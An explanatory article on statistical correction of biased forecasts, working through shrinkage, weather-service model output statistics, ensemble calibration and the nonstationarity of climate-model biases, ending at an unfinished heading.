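# Correcting technology forecasts whose past errors ran in one direction

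## What is a forecast bias, and when does removing it improve the next forecast?

Forecast bias is the tendency of a set of forecasts to err in the same direction. A weather model can run too cold month after month, large projects tend to cost more than their budgets, and many forecasts of AI test scores have proved too low. Bias correction measures this tendency in past forecasts and adjusts the next one to offset it. Weather services do this routinely, and project planners, economists and researchers who study probability judgements have their own methods. All of these methods depend on the next error resembling earlier ones, and much of the difficulty is in estimating the bias from a limited record of past errors.

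A forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast, so a positive error means the outcome was higher than forecast. If the forecast is 60 and the outcome is 72, the error is +12. The bias is the average error over a stated set of forecasts. It describes only that set. For example, the same person may forecast test scores too low on average and show no bias on elections. Many meteorologists subtract the other way round. Glahn (2012), in *MOS temperature and dewpoint forecasts*, subtracts each observation from the forecast, so a bias he would report as +2 degrees is −2 degrees here.

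Suppose a forecaster predicted the percentage scores on five tests, and her errors (actual score minus forecast) were +12, +4, +20, −3 and +7 points. The average error, +8 points, is the bias of these five forecasts. Should she add 8 points to her sixth forecast?

### Correcting a bias without explaining it

*Forecast Recalibration and Multimodel Combination* (Siegert and Stephenson, 2019) loosely divides forecast errors into systematic ones, which are at least partly predictable from past experience, and random ones, which are unpredictable. Training material for weather forecasters from UCAR, an American consortium for atmospheric research, illustrates the difference with someone throwing a ball. A flaw in the throwing style is a bias that practice can correct, but practice can't remove the effects of shifting wind or imperfections in the ball.

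A forecaster can remove a bias without knowing its cause. Siegert and Stephenson give the example of a temperature forecast that experience shows to be consistently 2 degrees too warm, where the rational response is to subtract 2 degrees from the next one. The possible causes they list are a wrong starting state, simplifications in the model, missing physical processes, and bugs in the code, and the correction is the same for all of them.

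The cause matters because it determines how long the bias will last. The five errors in the example would look the same whether the forecaster ran 8 points low out of habitual caution or because the examiners happened to mark leniently that year. The bias may well continue into the sixth test if caution caused it, but it probably won't if lenient marking did.

### How squared error splits in two

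Statisticians usually score a set of forecasts by squaring each error and averaging the squares. Squaring makes one miss of 20 points count as much as four misses of 10. It also has a convenient property. Call the bias b and write each error as b plus a remainder u. The square of b + u is b² + 2bu + u². The remainders average zero, because b is already the average error, so the middle term vanishes when one averages over all the forecasts. That leaves b² plus the average of u², and the average of u² is the variance:

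average squared error = bias² + variance

In the example the squared errors are 144, 16, 400, 9 and 49, which average 123.6. The squared bias is 64. Subtracting the bias of 8 from each error leaves +4, −4, +12, −11 and −1, whose squares average 59.6, and 64 + 59.6 = 123.6. Adding 8 points to all five forecasts would therefore have cut the average squared error by about half. The other half is random error, which a constant shift can't reduce.

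Systematic error can involve more than a constant shift. Blanc (2016), in *Bias–Variance Aware Integration of Judgmental Forecasts and Statistical Models*, uses the economist Henri Theil's finer split of squared error, which also separates out the part that comes from forecasts moving too much or too little with the outcomes. A forecaster can be right on average even though her high forecasts are always too high. Correcting this requires estimating both a slope and a shift from the same few cases.

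### What five errors can support

The calculation above overstates the benefit of the correction, since it applies the 8 points to the same errors that produced them. The goal is to improve the sixth forecast, so b has to mean the forecaster's long-run bias, the average error she would make over a great many such forecasts. The 8 points are only an estimate of it.

The quality of the estimate depends on the typical size of a random error and the number of cases, n. The standard deviation σ, which is the square root of the variance, measures the typical size. The squared remainders sum to 298, and the usual practice is to divide by 4 instead of 5, because remainders measured from their own average come out slightly too small. That gives a variance of 74.5 and a σ of about 8.6 points. If the errors are independent, so that one of them carries no information about the random part of the next,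 their average scatters around b with a variance of σ²/n. The square root of that variance, σ/√n, is the standard error, which here is √(74.5/5), or about 3.9 points.

If she leaves a new forecast alone, its expected squared error is σ² + b². Adding the estimated bias removes b² but adds the variance of the estimate, so the expected squared error becomes σ² + σ²/n. The correction therefore helps on average **only if |b| exceeds σ/√n**. Rasmusen (2021), in *Understanding Shrinkage Estimators*, reaches the same condition for n = 1, where using the single observation to estimate an unknown mean beats guessing zero only when the true mean is larger than σ.

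The smaller the bias, the more past cases the rule requires before correction is worthwhile. With σ at 8.6, a long-run bias of 8 points is worth correcting after two cases, a bias of 2 points after 19, and a bias of 1 point after 75. Blanc derives the equivalent threshold for a correction that also fits a slope. If forecasts and outcomes are normally distributed, it is the random part of the squared error divided by the systematic part, plus 3. He concludes that 10 to 20 past cases usually suffice when the bias is substantial, and warns that outliers raise the number. An older study he reviews, in which Moriarty corrected six years of sales forecasts in 1985, fits the pattern. Moriarty found a bias in four of the years, but the correction brought a significant gain in only two, and the bias was much smaller in the other two.

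Corrections more complex than a shift can need far more data. *When correcting for regression to the mean is worse than no correction* (2025) compares methods for a problem in ecology and finds that, with fewer than 50 cases, the uncorrected estimate had the lowest squared error of the three practical options. The threshold of 50 should not be applied to a simple average of past errors, because one of the corrections tested can produce extreme values in small samples. But the mechanism is the same, since a noisy correction can cause more error than the known bias it was meant to remove.

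### Correcting by less than the full amount

Nothing obliges the forecaster to choose between 8 points and none. Suppose she adds a fraction w of the estimated bias. The part of the bias that remains is (1 − w)b, and the scatter that she brings in has variance w²σ²/n, so the correction leaves an expected extra squared error of

(1 − w)²b² + w²σ²/n

Raising w reduces the first term and increases the second. Their sum is smallest at **w = b²/(b² + σ²/n)**. Statisticians call this weighting shrinkage because it pulls the estimate towards zero. The table shows the results of applying this formula to the example, where σ²/n is 14.9, for several possible values of the long-run bias.

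| Long-run bias (points) | Extra squared error, no correction | Extra squared error, full correction | Best weight w | Extra squared error, best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 14.9 | 0.21 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 16 | 14.9 | 0.52 | 7.7 |
| 8 | 64 | 14.9 | 0.81 | 12.1 |
| 12 | 144 | 14.9 | 0.91 | 13.5 |

The best weight depends on b, which nobody knows. Rasmusen calls the estimator that uses this weight the oracle estimator, because one would have to ask an oracle for the inputs. The obvious solution is to substitute the estimate of b. With an estimate of 8, the weight is 64/78.9, or about 0.81, and the correction is about 6.5 points.

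The plug-in weight tends to be slightly too high. In *Detecting and Mitigating Group Bias in Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, Persson, Bakker and colleagues (2026) derive the same weight for a marketing problem at the travel site Booking.com, where a model's predictions of how customers respond to an offer were biased for whole countries. They warn that subtracting each country's full estimated bias can fit noise, especially where data are thin. They also explain that the weight is too high because the square of a noisy estimate exceeds the square of the true value by σ²/n on average. Subtracting σ²/n in the example reduces 64 to 49.1 and the weight to 0.77, which gives a correction of 6.1 points instead of 6.5. That difference is small compared with the standard error of 3.9.

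Estimating the weight can itself add error. The statistician James R. Thompson found that a procedure of this kind lowers squared error when the true mean is small relative to its standard error and raises it when the true mean is large. A forecaster with good reason to expect a large bias should therefore shrink the estimated bias little or not at all.

Another option, also described by Persson and colleagues, is to correct in full or not at all, depending on a statistical test. At the conventional 5 percent level, their test leads to a correction when the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. The estimate in the example is 2.07 standard errors from zero, so the forecast would be corrected. But they had at least 10,000 observations per country. With five cases, σ is itself a rough estimate, and the standard allowance for that raises the threshold to 2.78, so the forecast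 would not be corrected. The choice of threshold decides between adding 8 points and adding nothing, which is a fair argument for a partial correction.

Whatever rule the forecaster uses, she has to score it on cases that were not used to set the correction. After an 8-point shift, the five old errors average exactly zero, whatever her long-run bias. A fairer check leaves out one test at a time and computes the correction from the other four. Without the first error, the other four average 7, so the corrected first error is 12 − 7 = 5. Repeating this for all five gives an average squared error of 93.1, against 123.6 uncorrected. This is a reduction of about a quarter, compared with about half when the same five errors are used to both set and score the correction.

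### Errors with a common cause

The standard error of 3.9 assumes independent errors, but the errors of past forecasts are often correlated because one surprise can cause errors in several forecasts. If half the variance of each error comes from a cause common to all five tests, the correlation between any two errors is 0.5. With σ still 8.6, averaging reduces the separate half of the variance from 37.25 to 37.25/5, or 7.45, but leaves the common half at 37.25. The variance of the mean is then 44.7, and the standard error rises from 3.9 to 6.7. In general, the variance of the mean of n errors with correlation r is (σ²/n)(1 + (n − 1)r).

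The long-run bias now has to exceed 6.7 points before a full correction helps, and the plug-in weight drops to 0.59, which gives a correction of 4.7 points. More data of the same kind would barely reduce the uncertainty, since the standard error would still be about 6.1 with a hundred such errors. These figures are also optimistic, because errors that move together lie close to one another and their spread understates σ. A forecaster who estimates σ from the five errors will therefore underestimate how uncertain the bias is.

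All this assumes that the common cause is absent when she makes the sixth forecast. If it is still present, it acts as a bias, and the average of the five errors correctly includes its effect. She can't tell which case applies from the arithmetic alone, because that requires some idea of what the cause was.

### The break-even condition

So far the long-run bias has been stationary, meaning that it is the same when the forecaster uses the correction as it was in the training period, the set of past forecasts from which she estimated the correction. Suppose instead that the bias has changed to b′ by the time of the sixth forecast. If she adds a correction c, the remaining bias is b′ − c. The correction therefore reduces the bias only if b′ has the same sign as c and is more than half as large as c in absolute value.

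Maraun (2012), in *Nonstationarities of regional climate model biases in European seasonal mean temperature*, states that correcting a climate model's bias makes its results worse only when the future bias is less than half the bias in the calibration period. In his simulations of European climate, correction helped on average but did harm in some regions. Blanc's analysis of judgmental forecasts gives the same threshold. When the forecasts need no change of slope, corrected and uncorrected forecasts are equally accurate if the old bias was twice the new one.

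In the example, a correction of 8 points reduces the bias as long as the new bias is above +4. If the new bias is +5, the corrected forecasts are 3 points too high on average, whereas the raw ones would have been 5 too low. If it is +3, the corrected forecasts are 5 points too high, and the raw ones would have been only 3 too low. If the bias has vanished, the correction introduces a bias of −8. The shrunken correction of 6.5 points has a lower break-even point, about +3.2, so shrinkage also gives some protection if the bias shrinks.

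The condition can fail even if the bias has not changed. The estimate of 8 has a standard error of 3.9, so a true bias of 4 is only about one standard error below it. Maraun distinguishes real changes in bias from apparent ones, which arise because each period supplies only a finite sample. The averages of two batches of five errors like these would differ by about 5 points by chance alone.

### Points, percent or logit

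A bias can be constant on one scale and change on another, so a forecaster who assumes the bias is stationary has to specify the scale. Maraun treats temperature bias as a difference but rainfall bias as a ratio, because subtracting a fixed amount from a dry month's forecast could make it negative. For a difference, correction breaks even when the new bias is half the old one. For a ratio, it breaks even when the new ratio is the square root of the old one. If outcomes ran at 1.44 times the forecasts in the training period, multiplying new forecasts by 1.44 helps only while outcomes run at more than 1.2 times the uncorrected forecasts.

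Percentages have a ceiling as well as a floor, so statisticians often convert them to logits. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds. For 58 percent, the odds are 58 to 42, or 1.38, and the logit is 0.32. At 50 percent the logit is 0. Suppose past forecasts of 50 percent were followed by outcomes averaging 58 percent. The bias can be described as +8 points, +16 percent, or +0.32 on the logit scale. All three give the same correction to a forecast of 50 percent, but they give different corrections to other forecasts.

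| New forecast | Add 8 points | Add 16 percent | Add 0.32 to the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18 | 11.6 | 13.3 |
| 50 | 58 | 58 | 58 |
| 90 | 98 | 104.4 | 92.6 |

One of these corrected scores is impossible. The others are all plausible, and the choice between them can decide whether a correction helps or harms the next forecast. If the forecaster's bias is constant in logits, it amounts to only 2.6 points at a forecast of 90. Adding 8 points then fails the break-even condition and leaves her 5.4 points too high, even though her habits have not changed. She may not be able to identify the right scale from her record. Between 40 and 60 percent, the three corrections differ by about 2 points at most, well inside a random error of 8.6, so a handful of mid-range forecasts would not be enough to distinguish them.

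## How do weather services correct their models, and why does it work?

The forecaster in the example had five errors to estimate her bias from. A weather service collects a new error every day at every station, and its forecasts come from a computer model that uses the same equations each day. Meteorologists have used these errors to correct model output since the early 1970s. They call this post-processing because it happens after the model has run.

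A weather model calculates the future state of the atmosphere at points on a grid. Kalnay (2003), in *Postprocessing of Numerical Model Output to Obtain Station Weather Forecasts*, gives several reasons why this calculation is not the best estimate for a particular town. Models have biases, represent terrain poorly, and may miss local influences. They also don't forecast some things people want to know, such as visibility.

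### Model output statistics

The model that the US weather service introduced in 1966 had grid points 381 km apart, and forecasters had to judge for themselves what its output implied for surface temperature or the chance of rain. Dallavalle, in *The Early Years*, describes the plan that the meteorologist Bob Glahn drew up in May 1967 to replace this judgement with statistics. The first product to cover the whole contiguous United States, a forecast of the probability of rain, followed in January 1972, according to Dallavalle (2020). In December of that year a paper by Glahn and Dale Lowry defined the method as model output statistics, or MOS. It has four steps:

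1. Save the model's forecasts for a given lead time, which is the interval between the start of a forecast and the moment it refers to.
2. Pair each forecast with what the station then observed.
3. Fit a regression, which is the equation that would have brought the past forecasts closest to the observations, as measured by the sum of squared errors.
4. Put today's model forecast into the equation.

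With the model's own temperature as the only input, the equation is

corrected forecast = c₀ + c₁ × model forecast

Suppose the fit gives c₀ = 3 and c₁ = 0.9, with temperatures in degrees Celsius. A forecast of 30 degrees stays at 30, a forecast of 10 becomes 12, and a forecast of −10 becomes −6. This model runs too cold in cold weather and is about right in hot weather, so a constant shift would fix the cold forecasts only by making the hot ones too warm.

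The slope c₁ also reflects how well the model predicts the weather on a given day. Three-day forecasts are less accurate than one-day forecasts, and the regression accounts for this because each lead time has its own archive. At long lead times the model has little skill, so the slope falls towards zero and the corrected forecast approaches the seasonal average.

Operational equations use more inputs, usually 10 to 20 according to Kalnay. These are chosen from the model's temperatures, winds and humidities, and sometimes from recent observations. There must be many more past cases than inputs, or the equation will fit chance patterns in the archive. The US weather service therefore pools similar stations into a few regions, but fits separate equations for the cool and warm halves of the year.

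Correction can reduce errors substantially. Kalnay reports that one-day temperature forecasts at eight US stations in July and August 1997 had a typical error (the square root of the average squared error) of 5.36 degrees Celsius with the raw model and 2.29 with MOS.

### A running average of recent errors

MOS equations stay fixed until someone derives new ones, which Kalnay says happens every 5 or 10 years, and the oldest case in the archive counts as much as the newest. The decaying average does the opposite and favours recent errors. Cui, Toth and colleagues (2012), in *Bias Correction for Global Ensemble Forecast*, describe it as a way to correct US and Canadian forecasts before merging them. The service keeps one number for each place and lead time and updates it whenever an outcome arrives:

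new correction = (1 − α) × old correction + α × latest error

The service measures the latest error against the raw forecast and adds the correction to the next raw forecast. If the latest error's weight, α, is 0.05, the old correction is +1 degree and the latest outcome was 3 degrees above the forecast, the new correction is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 3, or +1.1 degrees. Each error's influence shrinks by 5 percent a day. The service needs no archive, because the old correction is all the method uses from the past.

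Choosing α involves the same trade-off as choosing how many past cases to average. If the model suddenly becomes 2 degrees too cold, a large α adjusts the correction sooner, but it also lets in more random error. If daily errors were independent, the correction would have a variance of σ² × α/(2 − α), so it would be as noisy as a plain average of (2 − α)/α errors.

Glahn tested four values of α on MOS temperature forecasts for 1,319 US stations between January 2011 and May 2012. MOS had already corrected these forecasts once, so the decaying average was applied to whatever bias remained. The second and third columns below come from the arithmetic above, and the last two summarise his results for the cool season.

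| Weight α | Days to absorb half of a new constant bias | Equivalent number of independent errors | Bias | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 27 | 79 | Reduced | Smaller |
| 0.05 | 14 | 39 | Reduced | Smaller |
| 0.075 | 9 | 26 | Reduced | Larger |
| 0.1 | 7 | 19 | Reduced most | Larger |

The two larger weights removed more of the bias but made individual forecasts worse. Setting α = 0.1 would have been better for forecasting an average over several weeks, but not for forecasting tomorrow's temperature. Glahn recommended a value between 0.025 and 0.05.

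The benefit also depended on the size of the bias. In the cool season of 2011–12 the forecasts were too cold, by about 3 degrees Fahrenheit at 11 days ahead in the central United States. The correction with α = 0.05 cut that bias to less than a tenth of a degree. In the warm season of 2011 the bias beyond three days was already very small, and the correction generally did not reduce it. The smaller weights still made individual forecasts slightly more accurate. Forecasts can run too warm for some weeks and too cold for others even when a season's errors average zero, and a running average can capture part of those shifts.

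The correction can also come too late. Glahn shows two-day forecasts for Appleton, Minnesota, where the cool-season forecasts were too warm in March 2011. With α = 0.1, the correction fell as low as −5 degrees Fahrenheit. The test then skipped the warm season and carried the March correction over to 1 October, when the forecasts were much too cold. The correction climbed to +2.5 degrees, but by the time it peaked the run of cold forecasts had ended, so over the next days it warmed forecasts that no longer needed it. With α = 0.025, the correction never rose above zero in October, so it never offset the cold forecasts.

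Some of this delay is unavoidable because the error of an 11-day forecast is unknown for 11 days. Glahn also limited any single error in the average to 20 degrees for one-day forecasts and 40 degrees for 11-day forecasts, because one faulty thermometer reading could otherwise distort the correction for weeks.

### Quantile mapping

Quantile mapping compares the whole range of past forecasts with the whole range of past observations. If 90 percent of a model's January forecasts for a town were below 6 degrees, and 90 percent of the observed January temperatures were below 8, a new forecast of 6 degrees becomes 8. If the coldest tenth of forecasts were below −12 and the coldest tenth of observations were below −11, a forecast of −12 becomes −11. The corrected forecast is Fₐ⁻¹[F_f(f)], where F_f gives the share of past forecasts at or below the new forecast f, and Fₐ⁻¹ gives the temperature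 with the same share of past observations at or below it.

Unlike regression, quantile mapping ignores which forecast went with which day. If a model's 10-day forecasts were no better than guesses, regression would shrink them towards the seasonal average, while quantile mapping would leave them as guesses but give them a realistic mix of warm and cold days. Quantile mapping is therefore less accurate on average, but it does not flatten the extremes.

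### Correcting the spread as well as the mean

Weather services also estimate how uncertain a forecast is. They run an ensemble, a set of forecasts for the same moment from different starting conditions or different models, and measure the spread among them. The spread usually understates the uncertainty.

*Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics and Minimum CRPS Estimation* (Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, 2005) used a five-member ensemble for the Pacific Northwest. Five forecasts divide the temperature scale into six intervals, four of which lie between the lowest and highest forecasts. If the observed temperature is equally likely to fall in any of the six, it should fall within the ensemble's range 66.7 percent of the time. For two-day temperature forecasts in the spring of 2000, it did so 28.7 percent of the time.

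Correcting the bias of each member hardly helped, and it made the air pressure forecasts worse. The share of air pressure outcomes inside the range fell from 53.9 to 40.7 percent, because the correction pulled the five members closer together while the remaining random error was large.

Their method, ensemble model output statistics or EMOS, treats the outcome as a draw from a normal distribution with

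mean = a + b₁X₁ + … + b₅X₅

variance = c + dS²

Here X₁ to X₅ are the five forecasts and S² is the variance among them. The first line is ordinary regression. In the second, c adds uncertainty that the ensemble lacks, and d determines how much the stated uncertainty widens on days when the forecasts disagree. If disagreement is unrelated to the size of the error, the fitted d is close to zero. Gneiting and colleagues choose all the coefficients to minimise a score that compares the entire stated distribution with the outcome.

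| Two-day temperature forecasts, spring 2000 | Average size of error (°C) | Outcomes inside the two-thirds range | Average width of range (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 2.49 | 28.7% | 2.55 |
| Each member bias-corrected | 2.28 | 31.1% | 2.44 |
| EMOS | 2.23 | 68.6% | 5.43 |

Simple bias correction produced most of the improvement in the central forecast. Getting a realistic range required the second equation, and that range was more than twice as wide as the ensemble's.

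They fitted the coefficients to the latest 40 days. For air pressure, they tried training periods of 19 to 62 days. Accuracy improved sharply up to about 30 days, stayed level until 45 and then slowly declined, presumably because the models' biases change with the season. They compared the periods on the same 39 test days they used for the final results, so the pressure results may slightly overstate the accuracy, although the level accuracy between about 30 and 45 days suggests that the exact choice mattered little.

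### What a new model version does to an old correction

When developers fix a model fault that a correction was offsetting, the raw forecasts improve, but the old correction now adds a bias. The final forecasts can therefore get worse until someone refits the correction.

In *The New AVN/MRF MOS Development and Model Changes*, Erickson, Dallavalle and Carroll describe how the US weather service introduced new MOS equations in May 2000 and planned to revise the underlying global model a year later. For three test months they fed the revised model's output through the existing equations. In March 2001 the corrected maximum and minimum temperatures were about 2 degrees Fahrenheit colder than those from the old version at most lead times, and less accurate. This led the modellers to an error in how the revised model handled the reflection of sunlight from snow.

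They fixed the error, but the forecasts for mid-April to mid-May were still too cold. In parts of North America, the old version had been too warm near the ground and the new one was too cold, so correcting for the old bias would have made the new forecasts worse. The service still adopted the revision on 16 May because it removed many false alarms for tropical storms.

Erickson and colleagues then tested which past data would have produced the most robust equations. The operational equations drew on output from 1992 to 1999, which came from many versions of the model. The researchers fitted one alternative to 1997–2000 and another to 1999–2000, the most uniform sample, and applied all three sets of equations to the revised model. The long, mixed sample gave the smallest errors and the short, uniform one the largest. Uniform data didn't help because they came from a version that was about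 to be replaced. The comparison covers only one month, so it can't show how much of the difference came from that month's weather.

A more direct repair was to correct the inputs by subtracting the error in the previous day's one-day forecast from the model's temperatures before putting them into the regression. A corrected input means roughly the same thing whichever version of the model produced it. In the test month, this removed about 1.5 degrees of the cold bias at all but the shortest lead time, and the new equations continued to do well from mid-May to the end of August.

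### Reforecasts and a test on 2019

According to Kalnay, MOS works best with several years of training data from a model that doesn't change during those years or afterwards. She points out that this conflicts with improving the model. Reforecasts remove much of the conflict. The service freezes the new version and runs it over past dates as if each were today, producing years of forecasts whose outcomes are already known.

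In 2005 Gneiting and colleagues considered reforecasting, which means running the current model on past dates, attractive but said it often required too much computing power. Version 12 of the US Global Ensemble Forecast System came with reforecasts for every day from 2000 to 2019, each with five members and reaching 16 days ahead.

Hamill (2021), in *Comparing and Combining Deterministic Surface Temperature Postprocessing Methods over the United States*, compared the methods on equal terms, using forecasts from one member of the ensemble at lead times from 12 hours to 5 days. He treated a European reconstruction of past weather as the truth, trained the methods on 2000–18 and scored them on 2019. For the regressions, he used three months of each year, centred on the month being forecast, which gave about 1,700 past cases for every grid point and lead time.

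Every method beat the raw model. The decaying average gained one to three days of lead time, so its three-day forecasts were nearly as good as the raw one-day forecasts. Quantile mapping did slightly worse than the decaying average. Regression on the model's temperature alone did better beyond a lead time of about a day and a half. The most accurate method was a regression that also used the other two methods' bias estimates as inputs. Hamill chose a larger α at short lead times than at longer ones, because random errors are small at short lead times and a few recent cases are enough.

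The regressions and quantile mapping left the 2019 forecasts slightly too warm. The model had not changed since the training years, so a new version can't explain this bias. Hamill concludes only that the 2019 bias was apparently unlike that of 2000–18. Slow changes in the climate system are a plausible cause, since Fan, Engle and colleagues found in *An Error Analysis of Daily MOS Temperature Forecasts* (2013) that the errors left in MOS forecasts mostly vary slowly, with the seasons, a long-term trend and a pattern resembling El Niño. The decaying average had the smallest bias because it kept updating during 2019.

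The regressions were nevertheless more accurate, because they reduced the random part of the squared error by more than their small remaining bias added. But their forecasts varied less than the real temperatures, especially in places where the weather changes little. Hamill suggests that a forecaster who wants to predict the size of a heat wave or cold spell might prefer quantile mapping.

### Machine-learned weather models

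Some newer weather models learn from past weather data instead of solving physical equations. *Statistical versus machine learning-based spatial interpolation of post-processed ensemble weather forecasts* (2026) notes that these models often have systematic errors, as physics-based models do, and need the same kind of post-processing. *Statistical post-processing yields accurate probabilistic forecasts from Artificial Intelligence weather models* (2025) hypothesizes that methods built for physics-based models work on the newer models without modification, and applies an existing post-processing system to both kinds.

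*AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) compares two ensembles from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, one machine-learned and one physics-based. Post-processing significantly improved both, and EMOS beat the alternative method on most measures, especially at short lead times. Post-processing also made the two ensembles much more alike in skill. The remaining differences were significant mostly at short lead times, where the physics-based forecasts were better. Part of the gap between two forecasting systems can therefore be correctable error, in which case comparing their raw forecasts overstates how much information one has that the other lacks.

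### The conditions behind the success

Weather services see outcomes daily, so they learn within days or weeks when a correction has stopped working. For a forecaster who issues one forecast a year, a decaying average with α = 0.05 would take about 14 years to absorb half of a new bias.

Weather services also have thousands of cases. Errors on neighbouring days are correlated, but even if 1,700 cases were worth only 170 independent ones, that would be 34 times as many as the five errors in the earlier example. This is why a weather service can estimate a slope as well as a shift, separately for each month and place.

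A weather model stays the same between versions, and reforecasts, which run the current version on past dates, show how it would have done. Human experts can't redo their 2005 forecasts with today's habits and without knowing what happened.

Finally, tomorrow's temperature does not depend on the published forecast, and the model does not shift its output because its last ten forecasts were too cold. The model's developers do respond to errors, however. In 2001, the test on March forecasts exposed the snow error and they had repaired it by 14 April, so a correction fitted to the March output would have been out of date within weeks.

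## What happens to a correction when the system itself is changing?

Climate scientists correct end-of-century projections much as weather services correct tomorrow's forecast. But the climate will have changed since they measured the bias, and they can't check the results for decades.

A climate model works much like a weather model, but scientists use it to simulate decades or centuries under an assumed path of greenhouse gas emissions and see how the average weather changes. Global models divide the Earth into cells 50 to 260 km across (Shah, McGehee and Gutowski, 2026, *Effectiveness of Multivariate Bias Correction in Hydrology and Agriculture*). Regional models simulate a smaller area in finer detail and take the conditions at its edges from a global model. Both kinds have biases, so people who estimate future harvests or river flows usually correct the simulated temperature and rainfall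 first. Nearly all these correction methods assume that the bias is stationary, meaning that it stays the same even as the climate warms.

### No matching days and no outcomes

A forecast for 14 July 2010 starts from weather observed a few days earlier, so a weather service can pair it with what happened that day. A climate simulation has run freely for so long that its weather on 14 July 2010 is unrelated to the real weather that day, and its cool summers fall in different years from the real ones. Without matching days, scientists can't fit the regressions that weather services use. They can only compare averages and distributions over long periods, usually 20 or 30 years, and apply a shift or quantile mapping.

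Suppose a town's temperature averaged 10 degrees in 1970–1999 and the model's average for those years was 8. The error is +2 degrees. If the model's average for 2070–2099 is 11 degrees, the corrected projection is 13. If the town's real average turns out to be 14, the corrected projection is 1 degree too low. For any correction by a shift,

error after correction = observed change − simulated change

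Here the observed change is 4 degrees and the simulated change is 3. The size of the correction doesn't appear in the formula. A shift only gives the projection the right starting level, and after that the projection's accuracy depends on how well the model simulates the change. If the town warms by only 1.5 degrees, to 11.5, the raw projection is 0.5 degrees too low and the corrected one is 1.5 degrees too high, so the correction fails the break-even condition.

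Maraun and Widmann (2018) argue in *Cross-validation of bias-corrected climate simulations is misleading* against testing a correction by estimating it from the first half of the observed record and checking it on the second. The remaining error depends only on how much the observed and simulated averages changed between the two halves. Over a few decades, much of that change comes from slow natural swings, which a free-running simulation doesn't reproduce at the right time. A sound correction can therefore fail the test by chance, and a senseless one can pass. For example, a shift that turned simulated Oslo temperatures into observed Madrid temperatures would pass if the two happened to change by similar amounts.

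Dixon and Lanzante (2018) reached a similar conclusion by experiment in *Evaluating the performance of statistical downscaling and bias correction methods*. The methods they tested generally improved the simulations but sometimes produced very large errors for the future climate. They judged that tests on historical data were unlikely to show when and where these errors would occur.

### Treating one model as the truth

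Scientists can test a correction on a simulated future. In a pseudo-reality test, also called a perfect-model test, they treat one climate model as the real world. They use its simulation of recent decades as the observations, estimate another model's bias relative to them, and correct that second model's projection. They can then check the corrected projection against the first model's simulation of the end of the century.

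Maraun ran this test with four regional models of Europe, built by Danish, Dutch, German and Swedish institutes. Each had cells 25 km across, and all took their boundary conditions from the same run of one global model. He treated each model in turn as the truth, estimated the others' biases in seasonal temperature and rainfall from 1970–1999, and checked their corrected projections for 2070–2099 against it. He then averaged the results over the six pairs of models.

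Correction reduced the temperature bias on average, and it worked best over the open Atlantic and the Mediterranean, where all the models used the same sea temperatures. It could increase the bias in these places:

- **The Alps in winter.** Snow reflects sunlight, and the ground that it leaves behind when it melts absorbs more, which adds to the warming. The models differed in how much year-round snow they lost.
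- **The Barents Sea, the White Sea and the Gulf of Bothnia in winter and spring.** Sea ice also reflects sunlight. The models differed more in the reflectivity of the surface than in the area of ice, so they probably represent the ice itself differently.
- **Central Europe in summer.** The models disagreed about how much cloud cover would change, and so about how much sunlight would reach the ground. Differences in soil moisture may have amplified this, because dry soil can't cool the air by evaporation.

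Southern France and the Iberian Peninsula also kept large summer biases after correction. Maraun inferred the causes by comparing maps of where the models diverged, without changing the snow or cloud scheme in any model, so these causes are likely but not demonstrated.

Results also varied a good deal around the averages. Maraun found that in the worst of the six pairs for each location, temperature correction still helped in only some regions. Rainfall correction did better, causing little harm even in the worst pair, except around the Mediterranean and in northern Africa in summer.

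A pseudo-reality test is better at finding failures than at ruling them out. If two models respond differently to warming, at least one must differ from the real climate, but two models that agree may both be wrong in the same way. Maraun's models also shared one global model, so the test did not cover that model's biases.

### Three ways a bias can change

Maraun describes three ways a bias can change. A commuter who adds a few minutes to a navigation app's journey times could encounter all three.

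Suppose the app adds 2 minutes for every extra 100 cars an hour, but the real delay is 3 minutes. With 400 extra cars, its forecast is 4 minutes too low, so she adds 4 minutes. Then a new housing estate raises the number of extra cars to 1,000, and the forecast is 10 minutes too low. Her correction still helps, but it leaves an error of 6 minutes. Maraun calls this a sensitivity-related bias change, because the model responds wrongly to an outside influence, or "forcing" in climate science. Greenhouse gases are the main forcing in his simulations, and he attributes the failures over snow, ice and central Europe to this kind of change.

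Now suppose the app is about right over a whole year, but she tests it over ten trips that include two accidents, each causing a 35-minute delay. The average error is +7 minutes. If she adds 7 minutes to every later forecast, she corrects a bias that the app doesn't have. This is a variability-related apparent change, in which a bias seems to have disappeared but was only sampling noise. Maraun found it in the driest regions, where a few summer storms can determine the rainfall average even over 30 years. He recommends estimating the rainfall bias there over a larger area than a single grid cell.

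Finally, suppose the app is accurate on dry days and 10 minutes too low on wet ones. If three days in ten are wet, the average error is +3 minutes. In a season when six days in ten are wet, it rises to +6, even though the app performs as before on each kind of day. Maraun calls this a mixture-related apparent change. A climate model might have one bias for thunderstorms and another for widespread rain, so its overall rainfall bias would change if thunderstorms became more common. The commuter could avoid the problem by keeping separate corrections for wet and dry days.

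Maraun thinks mixture changes play only a minor role, since the other two kinds explained the largest failures. But he didn't sort his data by weather type, so his test couldn't have detected mixture changes directly.

Bonnet, Boucher and colleagues (2022), in *Sensitivity of bias adjustment methods to low-frequency internal climate variability*, measured how much sampling noise can distort a bias correction. They used runs of a single climate model that differed only in their starting conditions, so any apparent bias between runs had to come from natural variability. The North Atlantic alternates between warmer and cooler phases that last for decades and affect temperatures in Europe. They treated two runs as observations, one in a warm phase during 1990–2020 and one in a cool phase. They then corrected two other runs, also one warm and one cool, against each.

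Bonnet and colleagues checked the results for 2029–2059. For the hottest 1 percent of summer days, the average size of the error was about 0.6 degrees Celsius when the corrected run and the observations had been in the same phase during the training period, and 0.8 or 0.9 degrees when they had been in opposite phases. The errors were generally larger than in the uncorrected runs. The researchers chose opposite phases deliberately, as a worst case. Still, a 30-year training period can be too short if the natural swings last for decades, even though it contains thousands of days. Bonnet and colleagues recommend a longer period or, failing that, simulations in the same phase as the observations.

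### Should a correction change the trend?

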